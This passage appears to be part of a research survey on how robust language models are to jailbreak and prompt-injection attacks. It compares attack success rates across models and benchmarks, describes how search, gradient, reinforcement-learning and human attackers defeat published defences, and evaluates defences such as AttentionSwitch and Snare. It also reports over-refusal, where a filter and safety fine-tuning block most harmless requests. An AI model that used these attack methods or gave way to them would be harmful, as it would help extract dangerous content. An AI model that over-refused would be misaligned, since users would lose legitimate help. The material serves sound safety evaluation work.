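### Why single attacks give different orders

Mousetrap, a text attack that hides the request behind several reasoning steps, succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and none to Claude Haiku 4.5. MML, which encodes the request across a picture and text, succeeded on 4.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 75% to Claude Haiku 4.5. Which of the two models looks safer therefore depends on the attack used. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two attacks' success rates is only 0.3.

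Results for PAIR and FigStep are somewhat more strongly correlated, at 0.5. But Llama 4 Maverick is the third most robust model against PAIR and the least robust against FigStep.

Reversals also happen within a single family. GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming are both search attacks. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 51% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 97.5% of requests to Mistral Large 3, while Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% for Gemini and 5.5% for Mistral.

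Averages can agree closely even if single attacks do not, because peculiarities of individual attacks tend to cancel out. If any two attacks have a correlation of r, then two averages over k attacks each have a correlation of about

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With r = 0.4 and k = 9, the formula gives 0.86, close to the 0.90 correlation between search and image attacks. This check is rough because 0.4 is only the midpoint of the two pairs above. It suggests that a model's result depends on its general robustness and on how it handles the particular attack, with little sign of a separate strength or weakness against image attacks in general.

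A model could be more resistant in general because it has a stronger refusal mechanism, as the shared-weakness view predicts, because its safety training covered a wide range of attacks, or because it has a good external filter. The ranking alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Some attacks reveal little about how models rank because nearly all models do equally well or badly against them. EvoSynth, in which AI agents evolve code that generates attacks, succeeded on every request to 18 of the 20 models. Most of EvoSynth's authors also worked on OpenRT. RedQueen's success rate stayed below 6% on nine of the ten models in the table.

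A low success rate can also mean that the attack did not work properly. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.5% of requests to Mistral Large 3, 21.5% to GPT-5.2 and 15.5% to GPT-5.1, but on no more than 3% to each of the other seven models, which would make GPT-5.2 the second most vulnerable of the ten. But AutoDAN-R, a related attack that uses more computing power, succeeded on 96.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. A fault in AutoDAN-Turbo or its settings seems a more likely explanation for the low rates than near-perfect resistance.

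### How the average and the worst case differ

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents turn published papers into working attack code. They reproduced 30 text attacks, with success rates that differed from the originals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. They ran all 30 on ten models with requests from the AdvBench collection, and GPT-4o judged the responses. They left out white-box attacks and attacks that use images or sound.

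Average attack success rates were 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B looked much safer, but some attacks still succeeded against them on most requests.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 30 attacks | 29.5% | 9.1% |
| Attacks that never succeeded | 6 | 15 |
| Success rate of the strongest attack | 94% | 82% |
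| Possible worst-case success rate | 94% to 100% | 82% to 100% |

The last row applies the earlier bounds on the worst-case rate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the separate rates add up to 30 × 9.13% = 274%. This is above 100%, so the upper bound does not limit the worst-case rate.

On average, GPT-OSS-120B is about three times as robust as GPT-5.1. If an attacker tries all 30 attacks, the difference could range from 18 percentage points in favour of GPT-OSS-120B to 6 points against it. The two strongest attacks on GPT-OSS-120B were Mousetrap, with a success rate of 82%, and RTS, with 51.1%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the two would succeed on 91% of requests (1 − 0.18 × 0.489). Attacks often succeed on the same requests, so the true figure may be lower.

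The choice of attacks also affects the highest single rate more than the average. Without Mousetrap, GPT-OSS-120B's average would fall only from 9.1% to 6.6%, but its highest rate would fall from 82% to 51.1%. A study that omitted Mousetrap would therefore have missed the model's most serious weakness.

The average attack success rate is still useful for comparing models, because a single unusual attack can't change it much. The highest rate for any single attack soon becomes too similar across models to tell them apart. In OpenRT, it was at least 99% for every model in the table except Claude Haiku 4.5.

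The best kind of search also depended on the target model. Fang and colleagues distinguish sampling, which draws several candidate prompts and keeps the best, from searches that revise prompts using the target's replies.

| Kind of search | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revision using the target's replies | 71.5% | 26.8% |
| Sampling | 45.0% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.1 looks much safer than GPT-4 in the first row and slightly less safe in the second. Its apparent weakness to sampling attacks is mostly a weakness to one method, JAIL-CON. Two of the five sampling attacks are versions of JAIL-CON, and they succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests to GPT-5.1, while the other three averaged about 23.5%. The stronger version of JAIL-CON never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B.

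The choice of attacks also favours newer models. Fang and colleagues checked 28 of the 30 reproductions against published results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so most of the attacks were already known to work on those two models. They then ran the attacks with the original settings instead of adapting them to each new target. Some of GPT-5.1's advantage may come from being tested with attacks developed for its predecessors.

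Results also depend on how an attack is implemented. TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1 in this study but succeeded on 23.5% of requests in OpenRT, which lists it as TreeAttack. DeepInception, a fixed prompt built around nested stories, succeeded on 0% of requests in this study and 19% in OpenRT. The two studies used different requests and judges, so a single result from either is weak evidence about how GPT-5.1 handles an attack.

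### Does the order survive a change of requests?

In the survey that gives the formal definition of a jailbreak, Xu and colleagues tested whether newer models did well on HarmBench only because their training had included it. They ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025 with HarmBench requests, then repeated the attacks on nine of the models with new requests that overlapped as little as possible with HarmBench.

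The table gives the average over all 13 attacks for each set of requests. The average for the new set is calculated from the individual rates. The table also gives the HarmBench results for two attacks. LLM-Adaptive is the closest of the 13 to a gradient attack because it uses token probabilities to choose changes to the text.

| Model | Average, HarmBench | Average, new requests | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR |
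|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | 26.2% | 0% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 21.7% | 5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | not tested | 0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 43.2% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 36.2% | 97% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 51.8% | 96% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | 46.3% | 95% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 60.6% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8% | 61.0% | 95% | 80% |
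| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 59.2% | 91% | 79.5% |

The models' ranking by average barely changed between the two sets of requests, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped first and second place, so these results don't show which of the two is more robust.

Individual results were much less stable. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-Max and on 74% of the new ones. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside a harmless task, went from 0% to 66% on the same model. Xu and colleagues cite the near-zero rates on recent models as evidence of better safety training, but their second experiment contradicts this for Qwen2.5-Max. The survey also gives two different HarmBench results for some pairs of model and attack. For example, FlipAttack, which reverses parts of the text, has a success rate of 26.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in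 one table and 5% in another.

Some models rank very differently under LLM-Adaptive and PAIR. Llama 3 8B is far more vulnerable than Gemini 2.0 Flash to LLM-Adaptive but less vulnerable to PAIR. Llama is also less vulnerable to GPTFuzzer, which has a success rate of 23% on Llama and 64% on Gemini. The ranking seems to reverse between attacks that change tokens and attacks that rewrite whole prompts. Access could also explain the difference, because Llama's weights are public and Gemini's are not. All four models that LLM-Adaptive failed to break were closed.

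The best evidence on real gradient attacks comes from Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on open models. Qwen3-4B was much harder to break than Qwen2.5-7B with GCG but not with PAIR, and extra safety training moved Qwen3-4B's results for the two attacks in opposite directions. Model rankings may therefore differ more between gradient and search attacks than between image and search attacks. But the study ran GCG for only ten steps, and nobody can run the same test on the leading closed models without their gradients.

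### Single messages and whole conversations

Cisco compared two ways of attacking 15 closed models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the results of 2,006 single-message attacks on each model and, across all 15, 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to earlier replies. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing and protection.

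The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on nine of the models.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
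| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Attacks succeed at almost the same rate against Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning when they use single messages. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite has the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning has the highest. For eight models, the rates on the two tests differ by more than 15 percentage points, with five models higher on one test and three higher on the other.

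The length of the exchange may not be the only cause. The two tests use different categories of content, and single messages succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that handles those subjects badly could do worse in the single-message test even if conversations made no difference to it. Conley and Chang also did not recheck the success labels they took from Cisco's existing process. To isolate the effect of conversation, they would need the same requests and the same judge in both tests.

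The results also contain evidence of consistency. Conley and Chang divided the conversations into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, the success rate ranged from 20% for the weakest strategy to 30% for the strongest. Within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was about 80 to 89 percentage points. Success therefore depended much more on the model than on the strategy.

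Four models appear in both this study and OpenRT, which allows a comparison across separate research groups.

| Model | OpenRT, search | OpenRT, images | Cisco, single message | Cisco, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.1% | 19.2% | under 4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 14.9% | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2% | 30.8% | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.0% | 35.2% | 24.0% or 34.2% | 43.5% or 88.3% |

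Cisco's columns give two figures for Grok, with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 do better than Gemini and Grok in every column, even though the groups used different attacks and judges. The order within each pair is less certain. GPT-5.2 does better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on images, and the order of Gemini and Grok in conversations depends on whether Grok uses reasoning.

Wang and colleagues claim that models which reason in writing are not inherently more robust. In OpenRT, attacks on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average success rate of 72.1%, almost the same as the 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the study mostly compares different models, which differ in much more than reasoning. Cisco compared Grok with reasoning on and off, changing no other setting, and found that turning it on cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. The two findings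 are compatible if reasoning makes a given model more robust but differences in safety training matter more between models.

### Results for models available in December 2026

Newer models have replaced most of the models in these studies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* regularly publishes test results for current models. Its chemical and biological tests use jailbreaks in single messages and in conversations, and it reports the chance that one attempt succeeds.

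| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order on both subjects. All the success rates are low, but each is for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give an attacker a 76% chance of at least one success on chemical weapons against GPT-6.2 Astra, and almost certain success against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating an approach that can't work.

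Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, where people adapt their prompts to the target. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, so the average success rate is a poor measure of what the most skilled attackers can do.

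These tests resemble manual search attacks more than gradient attacks. The chemical and biological scores also combine results from single messages and conversations, which can hide reversals like those in Cisco's results. A model might rank first overall because it resists most single-message attacks, yet do worse than its rivals in long conversations.

The testing company Artificial Analysis released another ranking, the Safety Index, on December 1. The index combines four public tests with a new one for common jailbreak techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons that can cause mass casualties. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

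The index scores refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. A model can raise its combined score by answering more harmless questions, so the score can't be used to rank models by jailbreak resistance. The index also judges responses to harmful requests by how often the model refuses, so an evasive reply may count against a model even if it contains nothing dangerous.

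Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifiers out. However, a closed model may rank higher because of its filters, even if its own refusals are no stronger. The same applies to rankings by cost, such as the one in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A company that adds a filter to an open model in its own product would need to test that combination, because neither ranking covers it.

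## Do defences built against one family hold against others?

Studies of defences can isolate the effect of a single change, which rankings can't do because they compare models that differ in size, training and filters. Researchers attack a model, add a defence built around certain attacks, and then attack it again. If the defence also stops other kinds of attack, its robustness has transferred.

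How well a defence holds against other families of attack depends on whether those attacks are adapted to it. Two recent defences stopped several kinds of attack they had not been trained against, but most of those tests used standard attacks. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, nearly all failed.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* used gradient, reinforcement-learning, search and human attackers. The gradient attacker was standard GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training that received a description of how the defence worked. It proposed a prompt, received the response and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. It had 32 of these sessions for each request, and the researchers updated its weights to favour prompts that scored well. The search attacker was a form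 of MAP-Elites with up to 800 queries per task. The human attackers were more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the main automated result for each defence. The figures for the four filters come from tests in which the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Search | over 95% |
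| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Extra training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Extra training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Extra training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
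| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable between defences. For each defence, they chose one or two attacks that seemed promising and mostly followed the test in the defence's original paper, so the benchmarks, models and definitions of success differ. Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly defences against jailbreaks, while the rest target prompt injection.

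The human competitors beat every challenge. The search attack succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the humans attempted, while at least one person succeeded on each. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a task while the search ran only once. The best individual among those who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

RPO is the only defence in the study that was tested against two automated families of attack. Its designers used gradients to find a prompt that makes a model refuse a collection of known attacks. GCG, a gradient attack run afresh against the defence, then broke it almost as often as reinforcement learning did. RPO therefore had almost no robustness to fresh gradient attacks that could have carried over to another family. The same could be true of other defences that seem to fail only against a new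 family, unless someone has also tested them with a fresh attack from the old one.

### Defences trained on known attacks

According to Nasr and colleagues, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train models on attack examples generated with simple rules and optimisation. Their developers hope that a model trained on enough varied attacks will also resist new ones.

Circuit Breakers, which interrupts harmful answers from inside the model, had already done much worse once Geisler and colleagues changed GCG's objective. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of requests. It scored attempts partly by how likely the model was to produce a harmful target reply, so it needed the model's token probabilities as well as its answers.

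StruQ trains a model to follow the user's instruction and treat other text as data. In the test, the attacker added text in front of the data to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. The attack worked every time, usually by imitating instructions from the system.

MetaSecAlign provides the best controlled comparison because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B and both models faced the same attacks. Its developers trained it without tools, against prompt injections built from templates. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email.

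| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The developers had reported a 2% success rate for the static attack, close to the 5% here. The training prevented most of the static attack's successes but hardly changed the share of tasks on which the search eventually succeeded. The search did need more than twice as many queries.

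Some of the jump from 5% to 96% may come from persistence rather than adaptation, because the static test used one fixed template whereas the search could make 800 attempts. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run a search of the same length that ignored the model's replies. The defence fails in either case, since a real attacker can both adapt and persist, but the distinction matters for explaining why it fails.

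Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of altered pictures gave little lasting protection. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and even then they resisted only those kinds of attack. Language models seem to have a similar limit, since training R2D2 against GCG did not protect it from past-tense requests.

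### The model behind the defence

The success rate of over 90% does not hold for every model. Without defences, the search attack succeeded on all AgentDojo tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, but on 75% against GPT-5 Mini. With defences added, its success rate against GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. The researchers think a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

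The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, even though a search-based attack broke the undefended model on three-quarters of the tasks. The static test therefore missed the model's vulnerability and could not show whether any defence helped.

Attacks succeeded less often against PIGuard than against the other three filters on every model, at rates between 49% and 71%. However, adding it to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will stop some attacks because it blocks nearly everything that looks unusual. PIGuard might lose some of its lead over the other filters if its operators tuned it to interfere less.

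### AttentionSwitch and attacks missing from its training

The best evidence that a defence can extend beyond its training examples comes from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights unchanged but makes some heads count for more and others for less. It multiplies the output of each selected head by

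α = exp[λ tanh(q · w / √d + b)],

where q is a vector that the head has already computed for the current token, d is the number of entries in q, and w and b are learned. The researchers set λ to log 5, so α always lies between 1/5 and 5. Training chooses which 20% of heads to adjust at the same time as it learns w and b. The target replies are the model's own usual refusals for harmful requests and its usual answers for harmless ones.

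Obidov and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine kinds: plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, PAIR prompts and six types of gradient attack. Without the defence, the models rejected 71% of these prompts on average. The table shows the average rejection rate after training on 15 harmful prompts of a single kind and 15 harmless ones.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered |
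|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.44% | 98.52% |
| GCG prompts | 97.18% | 97.96% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.32% | 97.00% |

Since six of the nine kinds are gradient attacks, these averages reflect that family more than the others. The results for PAIR are a better test of whether robustness transfers between families. Training on GCG prompts alone raised the average rejection rate for PAIR prompts from 49% to 92%, so protection learned from a gradient attack extended to a search attack.

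Models given ordinary safety fine-tuning on 30 examples also rejected 96% of the attacks, but they answered only 25% of harmless requests. AttentionSwitch mostly avoided this over-refusal. Models trained with it on plain requests refused 10.3% of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to shoot a goal in football, compared with 8.6% without the defence.

Training on plain requests may work because the models can already refuse them, and the training strengthens that response. This would fit a shared refusal mechanism, although the researchers did not test whether every attack acts on the same heads.

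Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. The table gives the rejection rates after training on plain requests, averaged over the five models. The static column is for prompts prepared without the defence.

| Attack | No defence | Defended, static attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

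The defence still helped when attackers could work on the defended model, but less than in the static tests. It reduced the share of successful attacks by 64% for both GCG and PAIR, compared with 86% for GCG and 88% for PAIR in the static tests. The loss was greatest for PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B, where most of the apparent protection disappeared. The undefended model rejected 71.5% of attacks. The defended model rejected 98.3% of the static prompts, but only 78.3% when PAIR could respond to its refusals.

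The attacks on AttentionSwitch were adaptive only in a limited sense. The researchers ran two standard algorithms against the new model without redesigning either to target the way the defence works, and they did not use reinforcement learning or human attackers. A specialised attack might lower the rejection rates further. These rates also can't be compared directly with the success rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because a reply that AttentionSwitch fails to reject may still be useless to an attacker.

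### Snare and traps for suffix searches

AttentionSwitch is meant to strengthen refusals, whereas Snare is meant to mislead the attacker's search. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models so that searches for adversarial suffixes would drift towards 100 rare "trap" tokens. Adding one of these tokens makes a suffix look better than its neighbours. But the training is also designed to keep the loss on such suffixes too high for the model to give a harmful answer, so the search should get stuck. If a suffix with a trap token does succeed, the token identifies the prompt as an attack.

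A prompt's traceability score is the share of its tokens that are traps:

Φ(P) = number of trap tokens in P / number of tokens in P.

The researchers set the threshold using ordinary text and got zero, so a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt.

Across five suffix attacks, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%, but the 1% excludes every jailbreak that contained a trap token. The defended models gave harmful answers in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or 8.3%, and Snare flagged 109 of those. To get the lower figure, an operator would have to check for trap tokens and block the prompts that contain them. The difference is greatest for the Transfer attack, which still succeeded on 30% of requests, always with a trap token in the prompt.

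Snare was built for suffix attacks but also reduced the success of three other kinds of attack. The figures for those three include every successful jailbreak, because the tracing method only applies to prompts with an optimised suffix.

| Attack | No defence | With Snare |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 38% | 4% |
| DrAttack, which breaks up and rewords requests | 41% | 8% |
| PAIR | 17% | 6% |

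The protection varied by model. All three attacks failed on every request to Llama 3 8B, but DrAttack still succeeded on 21% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 14% to 10%, which could be chance with 100 requests. PAIR also had only three parallel attempts of three rounds each, a tenth of the queries in its original version. Du and colleagues checked that the models kept most of their ability on standard exams, but such exams don't measure whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

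The explicitly adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen2.5-7B. Some attacks used knowledge of the trap tokens to avoid them, one was penalised for using them, and others ran for up to 4,000 steps instead of 500. None succeeded, including the one that avoided all the trap tokens, so the defence did not depend on attacks using them.

This does test one possible response to Snare, but GCG was a weak choice of attack. It succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended Qwen model, whereas a random suffix search called JSAA succeeded on 94%. JSAA also had the highest rate of untraced jailbreaks on Qwen with Snare in place, at 5%. An attacker who knew about the traps would therefore have more reason to adapt JSAA than GCG. Even the longest GCG run, at 4,000 steps, would have tried only as many candidates as the original 2023 attack (256,000) if it kept the standard setting of 64 per step.

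A defence can also block a gradient attack by making the gradients misleading, without removing the underlying weakness. Snare may do this, since Du and colleagues observed an irregular loss surface under it. However, handwritten jailbreaks and DrAttack were also less successful against Snare, and neither uses gradients, which suggests that Snare does more than mislead gradient attacks. Testing it with an adaptive search attack or a human tester would show more clearly whether the weakness remains.

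### A defence against prompt injection faces a related attack

Even a static attack can get past a defence if it uses a route the defence was not designed to cover. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studies an attacker that has no tools but can talk to an AI agent that does. The attacker tries to persuade the agent to do something it would normally refuse, such as revealing a customer's passport number. Software then checks whether the agent used the forbidden tool, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion of the reply.

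Slingshot is a small open model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out these attacks. On 41 difficult tasks outside its training set, it succeeded in 67.0% of attempts against Qwen2.5-32B, the model it had trained against. The same attacker without that training succeeded in 1.7%. Slingshot mostly learned to write short commands rather than hold a persuasive conversation.

The researchers then tried Slingshot on Meta-SecAlign-8B and the Llama model it was built from. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a smaller relative of the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues broke. The table shows the average success rate over the 41 tasks, with 100 attempts at each.

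| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a harmless system prompt | 0.4% | 20.0% |
| Untrained, with instructions to attack | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Slingshot | 11.5% | 39.2% |

The defended model was more than three times as vulnerable to Slingshot as the undefended one. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that intensive training against one weakness may erode a model's general safety. But the extra training may simply have made the model more willing to carry out these tasks for anyone, since in their baselines it was already much more compliant when the attacker had no special training or strategy. The 0.4% should be treated with some caution because the paper gives the same four baseline results for Llama 8B and Llama 70B, which may be a copying error. The second row, however, shows a gap in the same direction.

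The test also left out part of the defence. Meta-SecAlign is designed for developers to put untrusted text in a separate part of the input, so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. In this test, the attacker's messages arrived as ordinary conversation. Nellessen and Kachman argue that many developers would deploy the model this way. Their result is a fair warning to those developers, but it does not show that the defence fails when used as designed. It also comes from only one defended model and one training method, so it can't establish that defences generally make models more vulnerable to other attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues did find a similar reversal in Qwen3-4B after extra safety training.

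Slingshot trained on a Qwen model and did not adapt to Meta-SecAlign, so 39.2% is the success rate of a transferred attack. An attacker trained directly on Meta-SecAlign might do better.

### Why success on unseen attacks is a weaker result

The studies of AttentionSwitch and Snare can both be right about generalisation without contradicting *The Attacker Moves Second*, because most of their tests measure something easier to achieve. A static test measures the average success of a fixed collection of prompts, while an adaptive attacker needs only one working prompt per request. Including several unseen attack types makes the collection more varied, but the prompts still aren't adapted to the defence. A good static result therefore doesn't imply resistance to a strong adaptive attacker, who could try the known prompts first and then keep searching.

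Static tests can still show what training has taught a model. PAIR rejections rose after training on GCG prompts, which suggests that training can teach a model more than how to recognise the attacks it has seen. AttentionSwitch also kept a substantial part of its protection when GCG and PAIR ran against the defended models, so some of that generalisation survives at least modest adaptation. The 12 broken defences therefore do not show that training on one kind of attack never helps against another.

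But the fact that a defence stopped attacks from an unfamiliar family is not yet enough evidence to rely on it. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, so a failed attack is only as informative as the effort put into it. The attacks in the AttentionSwitch and Snare studies involved much less effort than those of Nasr and colleagues.

A more direct experiment would build a defence from GCG examples alone, then run fresh gradient and search attacks against it with equal computing budgets. It would also include attacks designed around the defence and count how often the model refuses harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues came closest, but the version they tested against adaptive attacks was trained on plain requests, not GCG examples. Images and sound would need a similar test, since all the attacks on these defences used text.

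## Do newer models improve against every family at once?

Each new release of a model is a chance to test whether robustness to one attack carries over to others, because the developer has changed the safety training and attackers can run the same attacks again. In the studies that compare versions most closely, success rates for different attacks often rise or fall together from one release to the next, but by very different amounts, and on some subjects they move in opposite directions. If the new training had strengthened one general defence, success rates should have fallen by similar proportions for every attack. Some new models are also easier to break than the ones they replace.

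Nearly all of this evidence comes from text attacks, most of them rewritten prompts. It can show that progress is uneven across text attacks, but not whether resistance to gradient or image attacks has improved at the same rate.

### Three Anthropic models and the same 7,826 requests

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests on ten broad subjects, from hate speech to cybersecurity. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the prompts, and a first scorer flagged possible successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four judges called the reply harmful.

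The tree search was a small version of TAP, with three rounds that each kept four prompts instead of the original ten. The persuasion attack rewrote each request without feedback from the target. Static obfuscation sent each request in six fixed disguises, such as Base64 or a role-play template. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. Tree search and persuasion each had one attempt per request, and obfuscation had six.

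| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Every attack succeeded less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. The success rate fell by 41% for tree search and by 86% for persuasion. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the tree search rate rose by 74% and the persuasion rate rose 18-fold. Fable 5.1 is therefore about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 to tree search, but more than twice as vulnerable to persuasion. A developer who tested only with tree search would have missed the larger increase in vulnerability to persuasion.

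Obfuscation succeeded 97 times in almost 94,000 attempts on the two older models. In 2023, Base64 alone worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4, so developers seem to have largely closed this gap in safety training. This result covers only fixed forms of obfuscation, and a search that combined encodings with other techniques might succeed more often.

Franco also ran PAIR on the two older models, but covered 38 of the 55 narrower subjects for Opus 4.8 and only 27 for Fable 5. The overall rates of 7.66% and 4.70% therefore come from different sets of requests. Both runs were complete for ethical and social harms, such as hate speech and harassment. On those, PAIR succeeded more often against the newer model, with 9.2% of requests to Fable 5 and 6.4% of those to Opus 4.8.

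The paper overstates the role of adaptation when it concludes that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining risk. Slightly more than half of the tree-search successes on each Fable model came in the first of the three rounds, and TAP normally writes its first prompts before the target has replied. Those first-round successes came from a well-chosen rewording, much like the persuasion attack's, rather than from learning how the target refuses.

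### Adjusting for prompts that got no reply

The three models differed greatly in how often they replied at all. Across tree search and persuasion together, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. An empty reply can't contain anything harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low success rate even if its actual replies are no safer. The overall rate is a product of two numbers:

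success rate = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts.

Tree search succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests to Fable 5, or 5.02%. Among the requests that Fable 5 answered, the success rate was 9.74%. Dividing 393 by 0.0974 gives about 4,035 answered requests, or 52% of the total. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Attack and measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
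|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, attempts answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search, success among those answered | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, attempts answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion, success among those answered | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Before the adjustment, tree search succeeded 1.7 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered 1.63 times as often, and its answers were harmful 1.04 times as often. Almost all of Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came from answering less often.

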